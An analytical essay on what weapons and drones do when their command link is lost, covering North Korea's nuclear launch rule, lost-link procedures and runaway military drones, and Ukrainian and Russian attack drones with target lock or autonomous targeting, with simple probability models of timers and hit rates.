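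North Korea's rule deters an enemy only if that enemy believes the launch order would get through. Analysts at 38 North warned in 2022 that a system centred on Kim gives enemies a strong incentive to target him if they doubt it would work in war. Kim might share those doubts and so have a reason to use his weapons before he lost them, which means a rule meant to protect him from a first strike could make him more likely to launch one.

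A public threat can deter without a working system to carry it out, as long as others believe it, and a bluff would carry less risk of an accidental launch. North Korea declares that it would retaliate without revealing how, whereas Britain shows that its submarines could retaliate but keeps secret whether they would.

### The danger of a mistaken report

Someone in North Korea would have to decide that an enemy attack had endangered the command system. Lee notes that the country has weak early warning, so its officers might have little more evidence than an explosion and a dead telephone line. An accident during a crisis could produce both. The word "immediately" discourages further checks, and commanders who expect enemy missiles to destroy their launchers may feel they have no time for them. Analysts cited in the Lincoln Daily News article *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use,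 including preemptive* warned that delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

An enemy could also trigger the rule without trying to kill Kim. In *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Jones (2019) examines jamming, hacking and physical attacks on a state's nuclear command. Such attacks might prevent a launch, but the target could treat them as hostile and prepare a nuclear response. Jones also asks whether the target could identify who was responsible. North Korea might blame South Korea for an American cyberattack, or for a fault in its own network.

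The rule makes nuclear war less likely only if it prevents enough attacks. Suppose that without it, enemies would attempt a decapitation strike in 4% of grave crises, and half of those attempts would lead to nuclear retaliation. The chance of a North Korean nuclear strike from this cause is then 2% per crisis. If the rule cuts attempts to 1% but makes retaliation certain, the chance falls to 1%. The rule then reduces the overall danger only if mistaken reports cause a launch in fewer than 1% of crises. If it cuts attempts only to 2%, the chance stays at 2%, so there is no benefit even if no report is ever mistaken.

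Letting officers refuse to launch would reduce the danger from mistaken reports but weaken the threat of retaliation. 38 North's analysts observed that a successor who wanted to survive might decide not to retaliate for Kim's death. A British prime minister can accept a lack of retaliation, and may even order it. But if Kim's enemies expect his subordinates to save themselves, they have more reason to try to kill him.

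## Drones that return, circle or land when the link is lost

When a surveillance drone loses its control link, its flight computer starts a procedure that the crew chose before take-off. The default is normally fail-safe, so the aircraft returns, circles or lands. The drone can act on the lost link alone because a mistaken return does little harm.

The procedure works only if the drone's computer, engine and navigation equipment are still working. In 2017 a US Army drone that should have returned to its base in Arizona, or circled nearby, flew to Colorado instead.

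### From the lost signal to the parachute

The RQ-7B Shadow is a 20-foot drone that the Army launches from a catapult to watch the ground. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions written in or after 2010, describes what the drone should do when it stops receiving commands.

If the signal does not return within 15 seconds, the Shadow flies straight to its Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point. It flies at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its assigned altitude if that is lower, and must stay inside the airspace assigned to the flight. It circles there for up to an hour. If the crew still has no link, the aircraft stops its engine to avoid damaging the parachute, then descends under it.

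The crew must enter all this into the flight plan before launch. The drone may fall where it waits, so planners need a place that is empty and likely to have good reception. The parachute system will not operate below 500 feet above the ground or above 2,000 feet.

The crew follows different steps when its voice radio fails, because it can still steer the Shadow. If the radio fails before launch, the aircraft stays on the ground. If it fails in flight, the crew sends the aircraft to the same holding point while trying to restore the radio, and lands it normally if that doesn't work.

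Small drones give the operator more choices. Skydio (2024) describes what its X10 does when the link drops. The drone tries to reconnect and starts a timer whose length the operator has set. If the pilot was steering by hand, the drone stops and hovers. If the drone was carrying out an automated task, it continues until the timer runs out, so it briefly has a continuation default. It then follows the operator's settings for whether to return or hover, how high to climb, how fast to fly, how long to wait before returning, and whether to land on arrival.

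The X10's operator can also set its return point in advance. If none is set, the drone goes to the last place where it tracked a person or object, or to its take-off point if it tracked nothing. An operator who has moved since launch, or who has forgotten that the drone tracked a car earlier, could wait for it in the wrong place. In war, a drone that flies straight back to its take-off point may also lead an enemy to its crew.

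### Working the timer

A simple model shows how much the length of the timer matters.

Suppose outages begin at an average rate of r an hour, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The chance that an outage lasts longer than the timeout T is then exp(−T/m), so the procedure starts

**r · exp(−T/m)** times an hour.

If a link drops twice an hour for an average of 10 seconds, a 30-second timeout triggers the procedure about once in 10 hours, and a 60-second timeout about once in 200 hours. The Shadow's 15-second timeout would send the aircraft to its holding point about every two and a quarter hours on the same link. These rates are illustrative, and a well-built link may trigger the procedure far less often.

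If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, an outage that has already lasted 30 seconds is no closer to ending than one that has just begun. Whatever its timeout, a drone that turns for home would have regained its link after waiting another 10 seconds on average, so nearly every return in this model is unnecessary.

The model does not hold under jamming, because an enemy can keep transmitting for as long as it likes. Suppose that jamming causes one outage in 100 and that this outage outlasts every timer, while the other 99 still follow the model.

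| Timeout | Average time between triggers, brief faults only | Average time between triggers, with some jamming | Share of triggers that jamming causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 10 hours | 8.4 hours | 17% |
| 60 seconds | 200 hours | 40 hours | 80% |
| 120 seconds | 81,000 hours | 50 hours | Over 99% |

Lengthening the timer beyond about a minute hardly reduces the number of returns, because no timeout can raise the interval between them above 50 hours. A longer timer does make each trigger better evidence that something is wrong. A link lost for 15 seconds has probably suffered a passing fault, while one lost for two minutes is almost certainly being jammed.

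Real jamming would cause outages in clusters, because a transmitter near the front would affect every drone within range at once. A link that drops once in 50 hours over friendly ground might drop on every flight over enemy ground. An enemy who blocks the signal for longer than the timer runs can send a whole group of fail-safe drones home without firing at them, a weakness that Strategic Air Command's bombers shared.

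A drone that can hover loses little by waiting except battery charge, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. One that holds its course at 214 knots covers about 0.9 nautical miles in 15 seconds and about 7 in two minutes.

### Warning other air traffic

A drone that turns for home after losing its link can surprise the pilots of other aircraft. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots where to go, but a drone's pilot cannot carry out those instructions without a link. The drone can still signal the lost link, because its radar transponder works independently of it. In the United States, drones now do this by sending the code 7400, which flashes on the controller's radar screen. They previously sent 7600, the general code for radio failure.

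Air traffic controllers need to notice the flashing code that signals a lost link before the drone turns. In *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), Dean, Lubkowski and two fellow students at George Mason University estimated how often controllers would fail to do so. They fitted a curve to reaction times from an experiment at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and ran 200,000 simulated trials. Controllers took 57 seconds on average to notice the code. If the drone waited three minutes before its first turn, 2.6% of them would still not have seen it.

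Their curve also implies that a drone that turned after one minute would surprise about 37% of air traffic controllers, one that turned after two minutes about 10%, and one that turned after four minutes 0.6%. But these results depend heavily on how many people react very slowly. When the students replaced their curve with a normal distribution that had almost the same average, the 2.6% fell to practically zero.

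Once they notice, air traffic controllers must learn the new route, enter it into their computers and clear other aircraft out of the way. Researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measured how long this takes in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020). They had ten air traffic controllers each work 14 half-hour scenarios with simulated high-altitude traffic in airspace run from Oakland, California.

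In 12 of the scenarios a drone lost its link and later turned onto a new route. The participants learned the route either one or four minutes after the code appeared, and the drone turned either two or four minutes after that. The drone's pilot read the route out over the radio, a supervisor handed it over on paper, or the computer displayed it ready to accept. The 12 scenarios covered every combination of these timings and methods. In the other two scenarios the drone either kept to its flight plan or never lost its link.

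| How the route arrived | Average time to finish entering it | Average rating of overall safety, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, by radio | 228 seconds | 7.7 |
| Supervisor, on paper | 110 seconds | 8.7 |
| Computer display | 63 seconds | 9.4 |

When the pilot read out the route, participants needed on average 108 seconds more than the shorter warning of two minutes allowed. In those 108 seconds, a drone cruising at 214 knots, the speed of the slower type in the experiment, would fly 6.4 nautical miles along its new course. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft at the same height at least five nautical miles apart.

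Thompson and colleagues recommended that air traffic controllers receive the route within two minutes and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes afterwards. Even that may be too little time without automation, since participants entered nearly all routes within seven minutes but took more than ten for the slowest. With automation, one participant never entered the route because he missed the small marker on his screen.

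The experiment is better evidence about workload than about danger. Aircraft came too close together only three times, and never because of the drone that had lost its link. Participants said they wanted more time before the turn, but they rated overall safety slightly lower when they had four minutes than when they had two. Some found the traffic lighter than at work, and no participant had to handle two drones with lost links at once.

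The recommended delays make most sense if a drone has two timers. It can change its transponder code after a few seconds, which does little harm if the link comes back, and hold its course for several minutes before turning. With two minutes to deliver the route and four to prepare, the drone would turn six minutes after changing its code, when nearly every brief outage would be over. It would have flown another 21 nautical miles at 214 knots. That distance is acceptable over California but could be disastrous near a hostile border. The Shadow can turn after 15 seconds because it stays in airspace assigned to its flight.

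### Returning at once or circling first

A drone has less room to wait close to an airport. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation in which five pairs of air traffic controllers managed arrivals and departures around Oakland. None of the controllers had handled drones before. They worked 12 scenarios in which drones lost their links and three in which nothing went wrong.

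In some of these scenarios, the drone lost its link just after take-off and came back to land. Aircraft broke the separation rules eight times, for a median of 218 seconds, when the drone returned at once, and five times, for a median of 140 seconds, when it first flew one full circle. Drones were involved in three of the eight events and one of the five. Circling once seems to help by giving people time to make a gap for the drone, but the researchers thought the numbers were too small for statistical analysis.

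The direction of landing also affected departures. In one set of half-hour scenarios, the wind changed after the drone lost contact, and the drone followed its old instructions and landed against the flow of other traffic. An average of 19.9 aircraft took off in these scenarios, compared with 26.6 when a drone without a link landed in the same direction as the other traffic. The participants had probably held departures on the ground to keep the way clear. A route chosen before take-off can become unsuitable during the flight, and nobody can change it without a link.

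When two drones lost contact at about the same time, drones were involved in five breaches of the separation rules, compared with two in each of the other sets of arrivals. The researchers concluded that airports could choose different procedures, with or without the circle, as long as each airport used the same one every time.

Both FAA experiments tested people, not aircraft. The simulated drones always flew the route in their instructions, and the students assumed in their model that everything on board worked except the link.

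### Aircraft that flew the wrong way

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched a Shadow drone on a training flight and lost contact with it almost immediately. It turned sharply right, flew into New Mexico and then headed north instead of returning or circling, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017). Army Times' *Army drone that vanished on Arizona flight found in Colorado* reported that, after a search failed to find it, the Army concluded it had probably crashed and broken up in the area. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found the drone 623 miles away, in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, with a wing missing.

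A Civil Air Patrol team that analyses radar data followed the first 500 miles of the flight but lost the track in the mountains on Colorado's southern border. The team's vice commander estimated the drone must have flown above 12,000 feet to cross them. The Army had thought the wreck was near the base, so it seems nobody matched that track to the missing aircraft at first.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, thought the Shadow could have made the flight and noted the strong tailwinds over Colorado. Fortune (2017) put the aircraft's normal range at only 77 miles, but that is probably how far away a crew can control it, not how far it can fly.

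If the published instructions applied to this flight, every stage failed. The drone did not go to its holding point or circle there, and no parachute opened after an hour. The parachute may not have opened because the system does not operate more than 2,000 feet above the ground, a limit that makes sense in an ordinary emergency. An aircraft crossing the southern Rockies at more than 12,000 feet would have spent much of the time above that limit. The Army was still investigating when the story came out, and the early reports gave no cause for the wrong turn.

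Scharre compared the drone with a soldier who gets lost during navigation training at the same base: "He's not going to keep going and wander into Colorado." A person would notice that the landscape was wrong. The Shadow had no such check. A simple rule, such as landing if it was 50 miles from the holding point, might have stopped it, provided that its computer still had the correct position.

On 2 August 2010, Navy operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The helicopter was programmed to return to base if it lost contact, but FlightGlobal reported that it veered north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington after travelling 20 nautical miles (23 miles). A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was still about 40 miles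 from the city.

The operators needed about half an hour to regain control of the drone, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*. The operators regained control by switching to a second ground control station.

Accounts of the cause differ slightly. IEEE Spectrum attributed the operators' loss of control to a software problem. The Navy told FlightGlobal that a software fault had let the helicopter stray from its programmed behaviour. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that an unfortunate action by a user had contributed. If one fault both broke the link and blocked the return, the Fire Scout's default depended on the same software as the link it was meant to replace. The Navy restricted the aircraft's flights and installed new software,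 and FlightGlobal reported that it was flying again on 10 October.

### Armed drones out of contact

On 13 September 2009, the crew of a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper lost the ability to steer it during a combat mission over Afghanistan, according to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. A manned Air Force aircraft shot it down in a remote part of the north, where it hit a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of injuries or damage to civilian property.

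Details came out the following year in military documents published by WikiLeaks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that its controllers had tried repeatedly to regain contact. As a last resort, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which destroyed the drone with a missile. Unlike the Shadow, which carries its last safeguard in its fuselage, the Reaper depended on another aircraft being close enough to reach it before the border.

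Another armed drone, an MQ-1 Predator carrying one Hellfire missile, lost contact with its crew on 20 April 2009, did not return to its base and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Searchers recovered the wreckage.

The crew of a Predator or Reaper fires its missiles by remote command, so the crew cannot fire them when the link is lost. No public report describes either aircraft launching anything after losing contact. This limited evidence suggests that their weapons fail safe even when the return procedure does not. But the missiles stay on the aircraft and may end up in a village, in a neighbouring country or with whoever reaches the crash first. Other drones can complete an attack after losing contact with their operator.

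Less is publicly known about how armed drones handle a lost link than about how the Shadow does. The Shadow normally carries only cameras and a laser pointer, although the Marine Corps once tested it as a weapons carrier.

### What crash reports leave out

Some drones that crashed after losing their link crashed for other reasons. On 13 May 2009 a Predator lost its return link, the channel that carries data from the aircraft to the ground, and never came back. Nobody had found a crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). On 4 September 2017 another Predator vanished 16 hours into a mission in the Middle East. The Air Force blamed a lost satellite link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons", according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

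A failed radio may have caused the loss of that Predator, but an engine fire or an electrical failure would have looked the same from the ground, because an aircraft that breaks up also loses its link. A return procedure protects against a failed radio but not against the other two.

In American practice, a drone is in lost link if either the channel to the aircraft or the channel from it fails. The Shadow's timer, however, responds only if the channel carrying commands to the aircraft fails. If only the other channel fails, the aircraft may still be receiving commands, so no lost-link procedure starts, even though the crew is no longer receiving data from it.

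Recent crash counts do not show how often lost-link procedures work. Matt White reported in Task & Purpose in August 2026 that roughly 40 MQ-9A Reapers had crashed since the United States stepped up hostilities with Iran in 2025. The Air Force has more than 200 Reapers. Hostile forces shot down most of the 40 over Iran or Africa, so bad weather, mechanical faults, crew mistakes and lost links together caused fewer than 20 of the crashes.

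A lost-link rate would also require the hours flown and the number of times crews lost contact, and a list of crashes gives neither. A drone that loses its link, circles for ten minutes and lands safely never appears on such a list. Suppose one fleet returns safely after 999 of every 1,000 lost links and another after 900. If the first loses contact 100 times as often, both will have the same number of crashes. The Shadow, Fire Scout and Reaper incidents show that the default can fail in several ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

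### Finding the way home

A drone must determine its position to fly to a holding point. Most drones use satellite navigation, whose faint signals an enemy can block or imitate. Blocking the signals leaves the drone without a position, but false signals can be worse because the flight computer may use the wrong position and carry out its instructions in the wrong place.

In an authorized test at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys sent false satellite-navigation signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. The drone began to descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. The team used civilian signals, which had no protection against imitation. The test showed that false signals could disturb a civilian drone's flight, but not that anyone could use them to land a military drone at a chosen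 place.

Iran had claimed to have done this six months earlier. In December 2011 it displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American surveillance drone, which looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's link and then misled its navigation, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said the aircraft had malfunctioned.

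The engineer's story would explain why the drone was in such good condition. But military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate than civilian ones, and an aircraft can also estimate its position from its own movements. A malfunction is also plausible. The Reaper and the Predators had failed to come home without any known enemy interference, and an aircraft that flies on without control may come down gently enough to survive. Neither government has published evidence that settles the dispute.

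If the engineer was right, the return procedure itself let Iran capture the aircraft. A better timer would not have helped, because the drone had correctly detected the loss of its link and the only error was in its estimate of its position. One protection is a second source of position that does not share the first one's weakness. The Skydio X10 can find its way back without satellite signals by comparing current camera images with earlier ones. Cameras are less reliable in darkness, in fog and over open water, so designers still have to decide what the drone should do when its two position estimates disagree and it cannot contact its operator.

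## Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack after losing their operator

A surveillance drone that loses its link can fly home and be used again the next day, but there is little benefit in returning a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and destroys itself on impact. Its crew would also not want it back armed. In the early years of the war in Ukraine, these attack drones often fell or missed when their link broke. Both sides have since fitted many of them with terminal guidance, so that the drone completes the attack its operator ordered. Russia has also begun using some drones that appear to have no control link and select their final target with onboard software.

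### Why falling cost too much

Jammers drown out the signals between a drone and its pilot. The Christian Science Monitor reported in November 2024 that jammers, once reserved for armies' most valuable equipment, had become common even in the trenches. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) wrote in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that interference had brought down countless Ukrainian and Russian drones before they reached their targets.

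If every drone falls when its link breaks, one jammer can bring down ten as easily as one. The link tends to fail near the end of the flight, after the crew has found a target, because the drone is then far from its pilot and close to any jammer beside the target. Larger drones have the same weakness. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) describes the FP-1 and FP-2, which pilots steer by satellite or through a chain of radios, as vulnerable to Russian jamming.

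Drones can also lose their link without jamming. On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones lost contact with Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* reported that those flying faster than 160 km/h drifted until they crashed. NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* reported that one commander's units lost more than $1 million worth of drones and stopped almost all operations for three days.

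### Target lock

To use what Ukrainian crews call target lock, the operator finds a target in the drone's camera picture and marks it. Onboard software then stores the target's appearance, looks for the target in each new picture and steers the drone toward it. The software doesn't need the link to the operator, so the drone keeps heading for the target if the link drops. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that Russia and Ukraine have focused increasingly on this kind of guidance since at least mid-2023, and that it can follow a moving target.

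In 2023 a Washington Post reporter watched a test drone carrying a bomb stay in the air after losing its operator, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine is testing new AI drones*. In November 2024 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, described several dozen such products, which the forces used selectively in special operations. Pavlov and Hunder reported a year later that some of these products were in thousands of drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which locked on to a target and continued after losing its signal.

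Target lock lets a drone finish its attack after losing its operator. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that it is very useful because operators often lose the signal before impact, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Russian jamming is one cause, and the design of the drones is another. He gave the example of the Hornet, a strike drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, which communicates with its operator through an onboard Starlink terminal. If the drone dives steeply or manoeuvres sharply during an attack, the antenna can lose the satellite. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the lock covers the last seconds of the flight.

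Target lock is a continuation default, because a person chooses the target and orders the attack before the link breaks. A drone that can follow a target by itself can still be designed to abandon the attack when it loses its link. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, makes an interceptor drone called the Blaze, which follows enemy aircraft using radar and computer vision while a person confirms whether to attack. UNIAN reports that the Blaze destroys itself if its link breaks, which is a fail-safe default. Interceptors often fly over the country they are protecting, so a missed attack could endanger people on their own side. But this default also means that an enemy could destroy a Blaze by jamming its link.

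### What the strikes reveal about hit rates

Accounts of single strikes are strong evidence that target lock can work, but they do not show how often it does. A pilot with Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, told Pavlov and Hunder that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the guidance. *Ukranian Drones* describes a 2025 attack on a building. After drones flown by people had missed, an operator released a drone called a Bumblebee, which lost its signal as it descended but still hit an outer wall. According to the account, nobody knew whether the explosion had harmed the Russian soldiers.

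The 413th, then a battalion, attacked a single Russian howitzer three times with guided HF-1 drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Try and try again! Ukraine's AI drones defeat Russian electronic warfare*. Even if the third drone hit after two misses, this would be weak evidence of the hit rate. The chance of two misses followed by a hit is 13% for a weapon that hits once in five attempts and 6% for one that hits seven times in ten. Units also choose which videos to release and have more reason to publish hits than misses.

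Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor drone's engagement cycle. That figure is the share of the work the software does after a person selects the target and orders the attack, not the share of targets it hits. UNIAN relays claims, without hit rates, about the LITAVR drone, whose operator controls only its speed in the final phase, and the TFL-1, a guidance module that crews can attach to several kinds of drone. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

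Hit rates depend so much on conditions that no single rate could settle the question. Let j be the chance that the link breaks after the operator has marked the target. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits 80% of the time and the software hits 50%. A drone that falls when the link breaks has a hit rate of (1 − j) × 80%, and letting the software take over instead adds j × 50%.

| Chance that the link breaks after marking | Hit rate if the drone falls | Hit rate if the software takes over |
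|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 77% |
| 50% | 40% | 65% |
| 90% | 8% | 53% |

The same software adds 5 percentage points in light jamming and 45 in heavy jamming. It adds nothing when the link breaks before the operator has marked a target. A useful comparison would therefore count every drone launched, not just those that reached a target, and would test drones with and without the software against similar targets under similar jamming.

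### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked four Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington research group CSIS, puts the figure at more than 40.

In a statement quoted by Janes, the SBU said that "some drones lost signal" and continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence, and that their warheads went off automatically when they reached the designated target. It did not say how many drones lost contact or how many of those hit anything. Pilots with working links could have hit all 41 aircraft, or drones operating on their own could have hit a large share of them.

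It is also unclear how much the software had to do. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes the navigation to ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists, which kept the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. An autopilot can follow a list of positions without recognising anything. Chatham House also mentions reports that Ukraine had trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would strike weak spots, but says the full details were not yet known. Janes thought that operators probably took manual control near the targets.

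Vasyl Maliuk, who then headed the SBU, said that each pilot was assigned a specific aircraft to attack and given a terrain model showing the houses and the route, according to UNN. A drone that lost contact with its pilot and kept to its plan was therefore still heading for an aircraft that a person had selected, which left the software little to choose. Parked bombers are also an easy case for a continuation default, because they are large, they rarely move and few civilians go near them.

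### The Molniya without an antenna

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone with a plywood body and foam wings. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who was advising Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna, had struck a Ukrainian facility. He had previously seen this arrangement only on another Russian drone, the V2U, which he thinks Russia uses to train its recognition software, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. "A drone detector no longer saves you," he warned, because many detectors work by picking up control signals. There is also no control link for jammers to break.

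According to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, the drone is thought to fly between positions that its crew entered before launch, then search for a target, identify it and attack. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. It is weaker evidence that the drone searched for a target, because a drone flying to a fixed point on a map would not need an antenna either.

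In a second case, on 6 July 2026, a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said the operators had sent the drone to that station, but its software selected the final target. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and did not reach the station.

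Investigators said they found unencrypted data on a computing module, including images of terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system should attack. Such data supports the claim of automatic target selection much better than a missing antenna does. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that it does not sell in Russia but that is widely available from resellers. Nvidia confirmed only the hardware, and the account of what the software did comes from the Ukrainian side and the experts who spoke to the newspaper.

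Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) says that artificial intelligence guided the drone entirely, but people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. In The Insider's account, the software failed to avoid an obstacle, rather than mistaking people for a tank of gas. A pilot with a working link might have steered round the building or turned away, but might also have reached the station and killed more people.

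It is uncertain how common these drones are. Mediafax reports that Russia has apparently used the autonomous Molniya widely around Zaporizhzhia. However, Digi24 reports Beskrestnov's view that automatic target selection is still in early combat testing in both Russia and Ukraine.

In October 2026, UNN's *Mysterious devices discovered on Russian "Molniya-2" drones* described flat panels on several downed aircraft that looked like satellite antennas. Some observers suspected a link to Rassvet, Russia's planned equivalent of Starlink. Beskrestnov disagreed because some of the panels were bent when they were fastened with cable ties, which could ruin an ordinary satellite antenna. He thought the drones probably flew by themselves with no other means of communication. However, the larger Molniya-13, which UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* described in December, still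 transmits data digitally.

### How much of the order a person gives

A drone that flies without a control link follows its default for the whole flight. This is a continuation default in the sense that somebody ordered the attack before launch, but the term is reassuring only if the order identifies a particular target. If the order is to attack any fuel tank in a district, the software selects the place and the object, and no person may ever see what it selects.

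Even ordinary target lock can leave part of the choice to software. The Hornet labels the objects it detects and the operator picks one, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). Mex said his guidance system had learned to recognise vehicles such as cars and motorcycles. If he places his mark from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the software adjusts the aim to the car. If two cars are close together, the software might have to determine which one he meant.

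| Drone | What a person chose | What was left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee in 2025 | A building | Course and speed |
| Hornet | One of the objects that the software had labelled | Which objects to label, and the final dive |
| Mex's drone | A mark near a vehicle | The exact object |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | A petrol station | The object to hit there |
| Molniya as Mediafax describes it | A route | Where to attack, and what |

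The first row is clearly a continuation default. In the last row, a person has authorised a search, and the drone may then attack something nobody had in mind. A map can narrow such a search. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone selected and bombed its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. The map's boundary limits where a mistake can happen, but the software still selects the target within it.

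Zhluktenko said that every system then on the battlefield kept people heavily involved, and Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make any decision to strike. This may be true of almost all Ukrainian drones, but Beskrestnov's remark about early tests on both sides suggests there are exceptions. Kot, in *Такого нападу на Україну ще ніколи не було*, also mentions an earlier report that a Ukrainian system killed Russian soldiers on its own. Without knowing what the system's operators had chosen beforehand, we cannot tell from that report whether Ukraine has gone as far as Russia.

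### Five seconds and ten minutes

Defenders of target lock usually argue that a person chose the target and the rest of the flight is short. According to Shumlianskyi, whose figures come partly from Russian examinations of wreckage, the Hornet's cameras can lock on from an average of 300 to 500 metres, and it dives at up to 200 km/h. At that speed, the rest of the flight takes about 5 to 9 seconds. At 100 km/h, the lower end of its cruising speed, it would take 18 seconds to cover 500 metres.

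A drone that flies to a search area without a link may be out of contact for much longer. The makers of the Molniya-13 claim a range of 50 kilometres and a speed of up to 120 km/h, which allows about 25 minutes in the air. A drone with similar performance but no antenna could easily spend 10 minutes flying to its target area.

| Distance covered | In 5 seconds | In 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking at 5 km/h | 7 metres | 830 metres |
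| Truck driving at 60 km/h | 83 metres | 10 kilometres |
| Drone flying at 120 km/h | 170 metres | 20 kilometres |

A drone that still has the truck in view can follow it for the 83 metres it travels in 5 seconds. After 10 minutes, the truck could be up to 10 kilometres from where the crew last saw it. If it could have driven in any direction, the possible area is 314 square kilometres, 14,400 times the area after 5 seconds. A truck that the drone finds there may well be a different one.

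The target may also stay where it is while the reasons for attacking it change. Glas Amerike's *Rat dronovima u Ukrajini* describes a Ukrainian crew in 2023 that was watching a Russian radar while a missile flew toward it. Jamming cut the video from their drone for about a minute, and when the picture returned, a smoking military vehicle was racing for safety about 50 metres from the radar. A bus could also have stopped beside the radar during that minute.

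Suppose that something happens on average once an hour that would make the operator cancel, and that such events are equally likely at any moment. The chance q that he would still want the attack after t seconds is then

**q = exp(−t/3,600)**.

After 5 seconds q is 0.999, and after 10 minutes it is 0.85. After 36 seconds it falls below 0.99, the threshold used earlier for a wrong attack that is 99 times as bad as a missed one. By that standard, a Hornet may finish its dive after losing its link, but a drone that has been out of contact for 10 minutes should not attack.

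These results depend on where the attack takes place. On a busy street, a reason to cancel might arise once every five minutes, so q would fall below 0.99 after 3 seconds, and even a short dive would take too long. Against a lone howitzer in an empty field, a wrong attack might be no worse than a missed one, so the threshold would be 0.5. If a reason to cancel arose once an hour there, the drone could continue for about 42 minutes.

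The calculation also assumes that the software stays on the right object. Shumlianskyi reports cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. The software may have lost the vehicle and fixed on the soldiers, or the operator may have redirected the drone, and people examining the scene afterwards could not easily tell which. He also reports misses in which automatic guidance failed to allow for small obstacles. If the software shifts to another object in 2% of attacks, even a 5-second flight fails the 0.99 test, although the operator would almost never have changed his mind in that time.

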